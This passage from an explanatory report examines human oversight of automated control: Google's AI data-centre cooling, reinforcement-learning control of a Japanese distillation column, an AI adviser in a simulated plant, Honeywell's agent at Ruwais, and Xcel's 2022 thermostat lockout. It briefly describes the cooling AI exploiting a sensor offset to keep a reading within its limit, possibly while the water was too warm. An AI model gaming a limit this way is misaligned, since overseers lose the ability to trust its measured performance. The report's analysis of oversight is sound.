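By early September 2026 the rule had not changed. The Mendocino Voice found no item about autonomous equipment on any of the board's agendas from January to August, and the board had not given the formal notice that opens public comment. The Farm Bureau had also pressed legislators to act, but the session ended on August 31 without a solution, according to California Farm Bureau's *Labor Budget Trailer Bill Reprieves Sheep and Goats* (2026).

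## Google's data-centre cooling: from advice to direct control

California's rule for tractors keeps a person at the controls, but Google has let an AI control the cooling of its data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind Gmail, YouTube and its other services. In 2016, an AI recommended settings for the cooling equipment and operators applied them. By 2018, the AI was changing the settings itself. The operators kept the right to limit what it could do and to switch it off.

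### The 2016 adviser

Computers turn the electricity they use into heat. Large cooling plants remove it with pumps, chillers (big refrigeration machines) and cooling towers, which release heat outdoors by evaporation. These machines affect each other. For example, making colder water in the towers takes extra power but saves power in the chillers. The best balance changes with the weather and the amount of heat to remove.

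DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, helped build a system that could find this balance. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how the system learned from records that thousands of sensors had already collected. One group of neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the whole building's energy use divided by that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not push the plant outside its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out, so the system was in advisory mode.

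In a test at one working data centre, cooling energy fell by 40 percent, but total electricity use fell by much less. For example, if the computers use 100 units of energy and everything else uses 12, including 4.5 for cooling, the ratio of total energy to computing energy (PUE) is 1.12. Cutting cooling energy by 40 percent saves 1.8 units. This reduces the 12 units of overhead by 15 percent, the same reduction that Evans and Gao report, but it reduces the building's total use by only 1.6 percent.

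Data Centre Magazine (2026) misreports both figures. It presents the 40 percent as a result for Google's entire fleet, and the 15 percent as an improvement in PUE itself. A 15 percent improvement in PUE would bring it down to 0.95 in the example, which is impossible because the building would then use less energy than the computers inside it.

### Why Google stopped asking for approval

In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) report that operators had learned some better practices from the AI's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling across more machines. But the operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

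The later system makes a new decision every five minutes, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. Assuming an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each one, approvals would take more than three hours of the shift, and a faster operator would hardly be checking the decisions. Pellerzi, a Google engineer, says in the company's early 2025 podcast *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi* that anyone who had to adjust the knobs every two minutes would lose their mind.

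These operators wanted automatic control, unlike Bainbridge's night shift, who wanted to run the process by hand. However, this account comes from the system's developers, and the one operator they quote is enthusiastic. Some chemical plants have also moved from approving actions to setting limits.

### Five minutes of direct control

At the start of each cycle, the AI receives the latest readings from the plant's sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use. The AI rules out combinations that would break its safety limits or whose effects are too uncertain and, from the rest, picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checks them again before applying them.

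On the ten-level scale of automation, Google went from advice at level 4 to supervision with override at about level 7.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The table groups them by who or what has the authority to stop an action.

| Authority | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Operators, in advance, and the local control system | Two-layer verification | Checks each action against the operators' list of limits, then against the local system's own limits |
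| The AI | Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the AI has low confidence |
| Automatic fallback | Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits |
| Automatic fallback | Constant communication | Keeps the AI in the cloud in contact with the plant |
| Automatic fallback | Failover | Puts the system in a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit |
| Automatic fallback | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
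| Automatic fallback | Backup rules | Run the plant when the AI is off |
| Operators, at any time | Human override | Takes precedence over anything the AI does |

Only the override needs a person to act while the system is running. The operators' limits apply to every action, even at night, when a tired person might approve an action without checking it properly. But limits can only stop dangers that somebody anticipated, whereas an operator who approves each action can also refuse one because it looks odd.

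### Why 40 percent and 30 percent are not comparable

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement under direct control rose from 12 percent at the start to about 30 percent after nine months. These figures do not show that the AI saved less once people stopped approving its actions.

The 40 percent figure is a cut in cooling energy at one site, from a test that switched the recommendations on and off. The 30 percent figure is an average improvement in kilowatts per ton, the power a plant needs for each ton of cooling. A ton here is a rate of heat removal, about 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that goes from using 600 kilowatts for 1,000 tons to 840 kilowatts for 2,000 tons improves by 30 percent on this measure, even though it uses 40 percent more power.

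The 30 percent figure also compares the AI with the plants' past performance. If Google replaced an old chiller during those nine months, the figure may include savings from the new chiller. If operators had already adopted practices they learned from the adviser, the past performance may reflect them, and the figure would leave out the savings from those practices.

Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety and reliability. For example, if the limits cap the water temperature at 10°C, the AI cannot choose 12°C on a day when that would be cheaper and still safe. Google planned to widen the limits as the technology matured, so savings could later increase even if the AI's predictions did not improve.

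### Turning people's limits into an algorithm

Two later experiments show more clearly what such limits involve. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a maker of building controls, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

The AI and the existing rule-based controller ran each plant on alternate days for about three months. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Alternating days allows a fairer comparison than using past performance as the baseline. Trane had already tuned the existing rules, so the AI might save more at an average plant. But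 the tests left out much of the year, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads.

Savings grew over time here too. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the AI had more data to learn from, they had fixed some software, or autumn weather left more room to save. Google's rise from 12 to 30 percent could have a similar mix of causes.

The facility managers and engineers set 59 limits on the AI's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that follow. The AI can always stay within the limits on its actions, such as a minimum temperature setting for a chiller, but it can only predict whether the sensor readings will stay within theirs, because the weather and the people in the building also affect them.

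Every five minutes, the AI generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings that satisfy the limits on actions. Ten neural networks then predict the energy use and sensor readings that would follow. For a reading with an upper limit, the AI keeps a combination only if:

μ + σ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation and u is the limit. Suppose the water may be no warmer than 45°F (about 7°C). If the networks' predictions for combination A average 44.5°F with a standard deviation of 0.3, μ + σ is 44.8 and A passes. If their predictions for B average 44.1°F but disagree more, with a standard deviation of 1.2, μ + σ is 45.3 and the AI discards B.

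The AI usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. Polybot's formula instead favours uncertain recipes, because a bad film does much less harm than a warm clinic. In about one decision in 20, the cooling AI tries a promising but uncertain combination to learn from the result, but it still chooses only from combinations that have passed the checks.

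### What went wrong with the limits

Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable one in advance. Some of their limits conflicted, so at times no combination of settings satisfied them all and the AI had nothing to choose from.

Other limits were too tight. The researchers discovered this by comparing the AI's decisions with the old controller's, which sometimes took actions that the AI would also have chosen if the limits had allowed it. Without this comparison, they might have mistaken the effect of the limits for good judgement by the AI. Some limits on sensor readings were so strict that both controllers broke them, and the researchers and Trane then relaxed them.

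Faulty sensors caused further trouble. Some stuck at one value or gave physically impossible readings, and others used different units from the limits. The researchers noticed some of these faults only after the AI had lost control of the plant.

One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply, whose reading was not allowed to exceed 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the main sensor was right. If the main sensor was faulty, the AI would have kept its reading within the limit while the water was too warm. Whoever sets such a limit must therefore also make sure that someone checks the sensor.

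People kept some decisions away from the AI. Written rules determined how many chillers ran, because a chiller should not start or stop more than once every two hours and the AI's predictions covered only 15 minutes.

The AI could take over only after the operator of the building's control system turned it on. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the AI broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could also turn the AI off whenever its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand. This made stopping the AI easier than restarting it and gave people a chance to find the fault before it ran again.

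### The evidence since 2018

The savings figures come from Google and DeepMind, and there appears to be no public independent audit of them. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the industry still cites the 2016 result. It cautions that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting what other operators could save.

Outsiders are also unsure what kind of AI Google uses. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) accepts the two Trane sites as field experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions. He excludes Google's data centres because they lack a public first-hand source. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call the data-centre algorithm similar to theirs but give few details.

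In 2018, Jim Gao of DeepMind said that the system was running in several data centres and that Google planned to add more, according to Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*. Pellerzi said in 2025 that Google had used AI to run its cooling plants for several years. He recalled savings of 15 to 40 percent but was wary of giving numbers. The number of sites and the AI's current limits do not seem to be public.

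### Are the operators "always in control"?

Gamble and Gao write that operators are "always in control" because they can leave AI mode at any time. To have effective authority, operators need a working control, permission to use it, knowledge, time and competence, and they meet some of these conditions better than others.

Operators appear to have real control over the AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Google's override takes precedence over the AI, and the old rules are ready to replace it. It is harder to judge from outside whether operators are free to use the override. An operator who switches off the AI gives up its savings, and may have to explain this to a manager. Records of how often operators switch it off, and what happens to those operators afterwards,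 would help to settle the question.

Operators often understand the AI's decisions only after it has acted. During a tornado watch at a data centre in the American Midwest, the AI changed the settings in a way that seemed counterintuitive to operators. On closer inspection, they found that it had done the right thing to save energy, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). Pellerzi describes watching the AI turn down a chiller and wondering, "what is it doing?" He realised only later that it was speeding up fans and pumps to get the same cooling for less power, in anticipation of the weather two hours ahead.

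In both stories the AI was right, but a faulty decision could look just as strange at first. If an operator needs ten minutes to understand a change, two more cycles will pass. The limits and automatic fallback reduce the harm possible in that time. Switching off the AI also takes less time and competence than correcting it, because the old rules take over and the operator does not have to work out a better setting.

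Operators' attention is a weaker point, because the better Google's AI works, the more their job becomes the uneventful watching that Bainbridge warned about. If they miss a fault that no limit covers, the claim that they were always in control could lead to them being blamed for a decision they never saw, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

The operators control whether the AI runs and set the limits it must stay within. When it only made recommendations, they also approved its choice of settings, but now it chooses them every five minutes without their approval.

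Their competence also depends on practice, as Bainbridge argued. Google already tests its emergency plans by shutting equipment off. In one exercise, staff refuelled generators as if the power had failed, and found that a tanker pumping at most 300 gallons a minute would take at least 24 minutes to empty its 7,200 gallons. Their plan had not allowed for this, or for the time needed to get through the gate and connect the hoses. Pellerzi does not mention a similar exercise for the cooling AI. Switching the AI off without warning on a hot afternoon would show whether the old rules still suit the plant and whether the operators can still run it.

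## Chemical plants and their control-room operators

If Google switches off its cooling AI, the old automatic rules take over. A chemical plant in Japan gave an AI control of valves that no automatic controller had been able to manage, so the obvious substitute for that AI is a person. The plant's owner adopted the AI for regular use in 2023, when the industry's experienced operators were retiring. More recently, an AI agent has corrected faults by itself at a working petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi. The companies involved have published little about which of the agent's actions the operators could stop.

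### What a control-room operator does

A control-room operator runs part of a plant from a set of screens. Automatic controllers adjust most of the valves and motors, while the operator watches the temperatures, pressures, flows and levels. When a reading crosses a preset limit, an alarm appears on the screen. The operator has to find the cause, decide what to do and check that the action worked. For some repairs, the control-room operator sends a field operator, who works among the tanks and pipes.

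Finding the cause of an alarm can be hard. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains that operators may have to combine several readings, allow for the weather and predict the effect of each possible action. According to *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), plants do not usually automate this work because the same alarm can have many causes.

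An alarm needs somebody to respond, but an interlock automatically blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep a pump from starting while the valve behind it is closed, whether an operator or an AI gives the order. Emergency shutdown systems stop equipment when a reading becomes dangerous.

The operator's decisions matter most between the alarm and the shutdown. If the pressure in a tank is falling slowly, an operator who finds the fault in time can restore the pressure and keep the plant running. Otherwise the shutdown system stops the plant, which prevents an accident but reduces output.

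Alarms can also hinder operators. One fault may set off dozens, and irrelevant alarms can hide the one that matters. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) mentions two accidents in which such problems played a part. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, overlapping displays obscured critical alarms. After the 2005 explosions at BP's Texas City refinery, investigators criticised frequent false alarms and outdated procedures.

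### The valves that people set by hand

The Japanese plant belonged to the chemicals company JSR. One of its distillation columns separates two substances by heating them. The substance with the lower boiling point evaporates more easily, rises and condenses higher up. These two boil at similar temperatures, so they are hard to separate.

The operators had to keep the product pure and the liquid in the column at the right level. To save energy, they also tried to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, the control-systems company that supplied the AI, reports that rain or snow could upset the column by suddenly changing the air temperature (Yokogawa, 2022).

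Most automatic valves in such plants use a method known as PID control (proportional, integral, derivative). In simplified form, the controller calculates:

valve setting = P × (gap) + I × (sum of past gaps) + D × (how fast the gap is changing)

The gap is the target minus the reading. Engineers choose the numbers P, I and D. Suppose the liquid is 5 cm below its target and still falling. The P term opens the inlet valve because of the gap, and the D term opens it further because the gap is growing. If the level then settles just below the target, the I term keeps growing until the gap closes.

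This method works well for one reading and one steady target. Yokogawa explains that the method works poorly when several disturbances happen at once or targets change often. A more advanced method predicts how the plant will respond and adjusts the controllers' targets, but it works poorly with rapid evaporation and major changes in the raw material. At JSR, neither method could control this part of the column, so operators judged how far to open the valves and entered the values themselves, day and night.

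### From a simulator to 35 days of control

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the AI's algorithm in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the results of each action receive a score. A hypothetical score for this column might lose points for impure product, a wrong liquid level and every tonne of steam used. If the penalty for steam were too high, the AI would learn to risk impure product to save steam.

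Whoever designs the score therefore sets the AI's goal. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, calls this design the key to reinforcement learning and attributes the AI's reliability to the process-control knowledge built into it. The AI's designers decided in advance how to weigh purity against energy, a judgment operators used to make each time they moved a valve.

JSR and Yokogawa gave the AI control in stages, over a project that lasted from August 2020 to February 2022.

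| Stage | What the companies did | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Trained the AI on a model built from the plant's design data | Whether the real column behaves like the model |
| Past data | Checked whether the AI's control was stable and how it handled past problems | How the column would have responded to the AI's choices |
| Live data | Checked stability and product quality, and asked veteran operators to judge the AI's instructions | How the AI copes when nobody corrects it |
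| Direct control | Let the AI set the valves for 35 days | How it copes with other seasons and rare faults |

An AI's recommendations from live data are a limited test of how it would perform in direct control. Suppose an operator keeps a valve 40 percent open while the AI, using the same instrument readings, proposes 45 percent. A veteran may find every proposal reasonable, but each new reading results from the operator's 40 percent, so nobody learns what an hour at 45 percent would do. Once the AI has control, it must respond to conditions that its own earlier choices helped create.

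The companies kept the plant's existing interlocks and, before taking this step, planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa does not describe the plan, but it probably involved either returning the valves to an operator or stopping the column, since conventional controllers could not do the job.

The AI then ran the valves for 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. The product met the required standards and JSR shipped it. Yokogawa reports that people only had to monitor the AI and that "basically, no human intervention was required". "Basically" may mean there were a few interventions, but Yokogawa doesn't report how many or why. It also doesn't report how often the veterans had disagreed with the AI's instructions at the earlier stage.

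After a scheduled maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued into 2023. By then the plant belonged to ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's synthetic rubber business. In March 2023, Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials announced that the plant would officially adopt the AI. They reported no problems over nearly a year in which the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C. The same AI model kept working after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown.

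The two companies also reported that the AI had cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 percent compared with manual control. According to a footnote, the comparison covers only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. If the column used 100 tonnes of steam a day, including 30 to maintain the level, a 40 percent cut in those 30 tonnes would save 12 tonnes, or 12 percent of the total.

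The companies do not explain in the announcement how they allowed for differences in weather or production between the manual and AI periods. Alternating between the AI and the operators, as Trane did with its two controllers, would have made the comparison fairer and kept the operators in practice.

### A simulated plant with an AI adviser

The ENEOS Materials test shows what an AI can do with a column but gives little information about the people who watch it. Researchers from Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria studied people in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The AI advised them.

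The experiment had 92 participants in four groups, and the test of the AI compared two of them. The papers give the combined size of these two groups as 46, 47 or 48, and the performance figures cover 21 people in each group. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, who received 30 to 45 minutes of training. Both groups had colour-coded alarms and written procedures on a screen, but only one had a box with the AI's suggestions.

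Each participant dealt with three faults, in tests of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The pressure controller on the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply fails, so the participant has to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A cooling fault sets off a flood of alarms, and the participant has to keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator makes the repair.

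The AI first estimates how likely each fault is, given the readings. It then chooses the action with the best expected result. In terms of costs, the calculation for each action is:

expected cost = sum over all faults of (probability of the fault × cost of the action if that fault is the cause)

In an invented example, the nitrogen flow is low because either the controller or the supply has failed. Adjusting the nitrogen by hand carries no penalty if the controller has failed, but a penalty of 10 points if the supply has failed, because the pressure keeps falling. Switching to the backup carries a penalty of 4 points either way. If the AI puts the probability of a failed controller at 80 percent, adjusting by hand has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the AI suggests that. If the flow then stays low, a failed supply becomes more likely. Once the probability of that reaches 90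 percent, the expected penalty for adjusting by hand is 9 points, and the AI suggests the backup instead. The real system revises its diagnosis in a similar way after ten seconds.

This calculation gives only a range, such as 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour. A second program, which uses reinforcement learning, then picks an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the range, the participant sees only the range. The researchers did not trust the second program enough to let it override the first, whose reasoning people can check.

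### Faster, but not in the alarm flood

Participants with the AI took control much sooner when one of the two nitrogen faults occurred. The table gives the average time before they switched the affected equipment from automatic to manual, as reported by Mietkiewicz and colleagues.

| Fault | Without the AI | With the AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
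| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Reactor cooling, with alarm flood | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

The AI group also triggered fewer alarms during the nitrogen faults, partly because the AI could detect a fault before the alarm went off.

In the alarm flood, the AI group may have done worse. Amazu and colleagues explain that the "response time" logged for this fault is how long a participant kept the reactor under control, so longer is better. If Mietkiewicz and colleagues used the same definition, the AI group kept control for 680 seconds on average and the other group for 788, a difference that was not statistically significant.

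Acting faster did not clearly prevent failures. Amazu and colleagues counted an error if the participant failed to restore the tank's pressure or let the reactor get far too hot. They found no significant difference in error rates between the two groups for any fault, although the nitrogen supply fault had milder consequences with the AI.

Colour-coding the alarms by priority, a much simpler aid, was associated with fewer errors during the alarm flood when the experiment's other two groups, both using paper procedures, were compared. But Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests on those two groups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result is still a reason for plants to improve their alarms before they buy an AI adviser.

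Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the AI adviser mainly when they are short of time, and the traditional procedures otherwise. Their own results do not support this very well, because the AI helped least during the alarm flood, which put operators under the most pressure.

They also conclude that the AI reduced workload, but the evidence is weak. Participants rated six aspects of workload, including mental demand, effort and time pressure. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI, and the overall score did not differ significantly. With six ratings, there is roughly a one in four chance that at least one would differ significantly by luck. The AI group's heart rate was also lower, but the difference reached even borderline significance in only one of two statistical tests.

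### Did the AI improve awareness of the plant?

Awareness here means noticing what is happening in the plant, understanding why and anticipating what will happen next. The papers seem to conflict on how the AI affected it. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract of *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that awareness increased. Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn that it may fall when operators rely too much on the AI.

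Both papers use the same experiment, and both find lower awareness in the AI group than in the other group. The positive findings of Abbas and colleagues come from comparing AI users with each other. Those who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions, or followed them more closely, tended to show better awareness.

These findings are compatible. Suppose participants without the AI score 4 out of 5 for awareness on average, while AI users score 3.5 if they follow the suggestions closely and 2.5 if they don't. Among AI users, following the suggestions then goes with better awareness, yet even those who follow them closely are less aware than people without the AI. Better awareness may also lead participants to follow the AI, because someone who understands the plant can more easily see why a suggestion makes sense.

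The size of the drop is uncertain because of how the researchers measured it. They asked each participant three questions during a test and scored the answers from 1 to 5. According to Amazu and colleagues, people without the AI were asked which of two alarms to check first, and why, but the AI group was asked what the AI's support was about. A low score in the AI group could therefore mean that a participant had not read the suggestion carefully, even if he or she understood the plant.

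The last question was the same for everyone. After participants had acted, the researchers asked them what they expected to change in the plant, and why. The "intervention" score, on which the AI group did significantly worse, appears to be based on this question. That lower score is the best evidence that people who followed the AI understood less of what they were doing. However, the researchers presumably knew who had used the AI when they scored the answers, which could have influenced their scoring.

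Participants also rated their own awareness after each test, and these ratings did not differ significantly. This is worrying if the lower scores are accurate, because people who don't notice that they have lost track of the plant have no reason to look more closely.

Eye-tracking showed that when an important alarm went off, people with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedures, which may explain what happened. Some used only the suggestions, while others checked them against the procedures. A procedure takes longer to follow, but it leads the reader through the diagnosis.

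Abbas and colleagues propose another program that would predict from the plant's logs whether an operator is about to fail. It could then suggest that the operator let the system do some of the work. The operator could still refuse, but the suggestion would come when the program predicted that he or she was about to fail, and an operator in that state might approve almost anything.

### Honeywell's agent at Ruwais

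At Borouge's petrochemical plant in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, an AI supplied by the engineering company Honeywell went from advising operators to acting for them. In January 2026, Borouge announced that a trial in live production had succeeded (*Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026)).

In *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, Russ Ford (2026) writes for Honeywell that the agent identified and corrected abnormal situations "with minimal operator oversight". He calls this a closed-loop operation, so the agent apparently made corrections without approval for each one. He does not say what the faults were, how many there were, or how often an operator stepped in.

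Ford also does not explain what the operators could stop. They might have had a minute to veto each correction, or they might only have been able to reverse it afterwards or switch the agent off. On the ten-level scale of automation, a veto would put the agent at level 6, while acting first and then informing the operator would put it at level 7 or higher. Ford recommends explicit rules on what an AI may recommend, what it may carry out and when people or existing systems take precedence. This is good advice, but he gives it to the industry in general and does not say which rules applied at Ruwais.

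The gains Borouge published are projections, and it does not report that the plant achieved any of them. According to the announcement, the results indicate the "potential" to raise efficiency by up to 20 percent, cut downtime by 20 percent and lower operating costs by up to 15 percent. The announcement also includes a 2025 target of $575 million in value, but that target covers the company's whole AI and digital programme.

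Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* reports that Honeywell turned the system into a product in June 2026 and planned to sell it from the third quarter. In several pilots, the system predicted alarm incidents 5 to 10 minutes ahead on average. A warning of that length could help operators considerably, because people without the AI in the formaldehyde experiment needed about four and a half minutes to take manual control after the pressure controller failed.

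The warnings are also less useful if many of them are false. An operator who gets 100 warnings a month, only 10 of which come before a real problem, will soon treat them like any other nuisance alarm. Neither Ford nor Hydrocarbon Engineering gives a figure for false warnings or missed incidents.

Ford argues that companies should expand an AI's role step by step. An AI might begin by giving early warnings, as Honeywell's does at a TotalEnergies refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and act within fixed limits only after it has proved reliable. This resembles the staged handover at JSR. But accurate warnings are only partial evidence that an AI can act safely, because predicting a pressure drop is easier than choosing which valve to move. JSR's veterans judged the control instructions, which is a better test of an AI that will move the valves.

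According to Hydrocarbon Engineering, the product can also increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities". If an operator who used to watch two units now watches four, she is responsible for twice as much equipment and has half as much time to understand each part of it. This is reasonable while the agent handles most faults, but becomes a problem if the agent stops working and all four units need attention at once.

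### When the experts retire

Both projects are partly a response to experienced staff retiring. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, counts the loss of such staff among the industry's severe challenges. Yokogawa adds that the AI relieves operators of manual work, which reduces stress and prevents mistakes. Honeywell says AI agents help less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering.

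The companies have a point, because the experts will retire with or without AI, and the realistic alternative to AI is beginners setting the most difficult valves by hand. On an ordinary day, an AI that has controlled the column for a year is probably safer than a beginner.

The harder case is when the AI fails. As Bainbridge argued, people lose skills they do not use. If five crews share the work in eight-hour shifts, each works about 219 shifts a year without setting these valves. New recruits never learn to set them. Engineers have also modified the plant since the first test, so even a veteran may have little practice with the column as it is now. Interlocks and shutdown systems can help stop it safely, but they can't run it to make good product.

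Automated process plants still need skilled operators. Yokogawa says it is a common issue that experienced operators have to stop automatic control and change the settings when, for example, rain suddenly cools the air.

There is less evidence on how quickly the skill fades. The formaldehyde experiment cannot show this, because most participants were students with little skill to lose. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials do not report testing whether operators could still run the column by hand after a year of AI control.

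Plants may already have some of the data they need. Amazu and colleagues point out that control systems record operators' manual interventions, but companies rarely analyse them. ENEOS Materials could use such records to measure how quickly its crews steadied the column by hand before it adopted the AI, then repeat the measurement every year. If the times got longer, the company would know, before an emergency, that its crews needed more training.

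Practice on the real column would take fairly little extra energy. Suppose manual control uses 100 units of steam to hold the liquid level and the AI uses 60. If people ran the column for one shift in 20, average use would rise to 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 62 units, and the saving would fall from 40 to 38 percent. The larger loss would be any product that an unpractised crew spoiled. Crews could make their first mistakes on a simulator, and the plant already has the simulated column used to train the AI.

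The retirement of experienced operators also threatens the staged handover. At JSR, operators who had set the valves for years could tell whether the AI's instructions made sense. ENEOS Materials is considering AI for other processes and plants, and will need people with the same experience to judge it there. Operators who have only watched an AI run a column would struggle to tell whether a new AI was running one well.

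## Home thermostats that utilities can adjust

In a demand response programme, an electricity company pays customers to use less power when demand threatens to exceed supply. Households with internet-connected thermostats can let the company turn down their air conditioning remotely, and they can normally cancel the change. On August 30, 2022, Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest utility, adjusted thousands of thermostats and did not let customers cancel.

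### How an event works

Utilities call each period of reduced use an event. Google, which makes Nest thermostats, says the utility notifies it of an event and Google's servers then change the setpoint, the temperature the thermostat tries to maintain. For Xcel's customers, the change is up to 4°F (about 2°C). If a family keeps its home at 74°F in summer, the thermostat might switch to 78°F, and the air conditioner stays off until the rooms reach that temperature. Anyone who gets too hot can turn the setpoint back down on the thermostat or in an app.

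Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes the consultancy Guidehouse's evaluation of the Colorado programme, AC Rewards. In the summer of 2020, Xcel called 15 events of four or six hours each, between 2 and 8 p.m. It cooled homes for two hours beforehand so they would take longer to heat up.

Customers get $100 for joining and $25 a year for staying. The $25 works out to $1.67 per event in 2020, or between 28 and 42 cents an hour. Xcel can remove customers from its similar programme for businesses if they opt out too often, according to the Center for Energy and Environment.

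Most new customers expected advance notice by app or email, but Xcel sent no emails, and few customers recalled a notice in the app. Customers generally learned of an event after it had started, from a message on the thermostat or because the home felt warmer. Warmth was an unreliable sign, since nearly half of the customers Guidehouse surveyed about a day with no event reported a change in comfort.

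The utility decides when to call an event, and software raises the setpoint by a few degrees, neither of which requires AI. Some thermostats use learned models for other tasks. A Nest learns which temperatures its owner likes, and a Honeywell model that researchers tested in California learned how heating and cooling affected the home so that it could move efficiently between setpoints. These models can change when the air conditioner runs, but they do not determine whether the household may refuse an event.

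### The Colorado lockout

On August 30, Xcel used AC Rewards to adjust customers' thermostats without warning them or letting them override the change. Temperatures were above 90°F (32°C), and Comanche 3, a coal-fired unit in Pueblo, had failed. Xcel had used the program 35 times in six years and had always allowed overrides, according to CPR News (2022).

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning in his partner's home near Denver. The thermostat displayed a message about an energy emergency and stayed at 78 or 79°F. Other customers reported homes as hot as 88°F (31°C). A thermostat locked at 79°F still runs the air conditioner above that temperature, so a home at 88°F probably had a higher setting or an air conditioner that could not keep up.

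Reports differ on how many people lost control of their thermostats. Denver7 writes that Xcel confirmed locking out 22,000 customers, while WPXI (2022) gives 22,000 as the programme's membership. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* gives 22,190 participants in Colorado, which suggests that 22,000 is the number enrolled. Xcel may have locked fewer thermostats than that, since some were probably offline, and many customers may never have tried to change the temperature.

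Xcel had warned customers on its website that they could opt out of events at any time, but that on rare occasions a system emergency could trigger one they could not override, 9NEWS reports. According to CPR News, the programme's public website did not mention equipment failures. Customers could therefore know that they might lose the override in an emergency without knowing that a fault at one power plant would count as one.

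Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout, saying that customers had joined voluntarily and accepted money for giving up some control. He called the event "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time". Talarico said he hadn't known Xcel could lock the thermostat, and that he took an emergency to mean a danger to life, such as a massive wildfire.

Another Xcel executive said the plant had failed too quickly for the company to give notice. This explains why customers got no warning, but not why they couldn't override the adjustment, because the thermostats could have displayed the emergency message and still let people refuse.

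Some customers did not know which programme they were in, or whether they were in one. When Lisa Bledsoe's home in Greeley reached 80°F that afternoon, she paid $99 for a technician, who found nothing wrong with her air conditioner. She later told Denver7 that Xcel had confirmed she was not in AC Rewards. But ten years earlier she had joined Saver's Switch, a separate programme that turns air conditioners off and on. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said Xcel had locked his thermostat even though he had never signed up.

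Guidehouse had identified some of the weaknesses almost a year earlier. It suggested sending notices by email or text and setting a temperature threshold for events. In April 2022, Xcel promised to communicate better about events and analyze temperature thresholds further. Guidehouse also advised Xcel to promote customers' control of their devices in its marketing, and anyone who joined because of such a message had good reason to be surprised in August.

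### Whether Xcel has given up the lock

About a week after the lockout, Romine agreed that Xcel should keep customers better informed but said more events were possible if the heat continued.

Xcel Energy's current enrolment page says that customers can "opt out of any event, any time". This promise is stronger than the one on the 2022 website because it mentions no exception for emergencies, but the page is only a summary, and the detailed terms may still allow a lockout. Google's page for Xcel customers says that a "critical rush hour event" can occur at any time of day if the grid urgently needs it, but that users can stop participating by changing the temperature.

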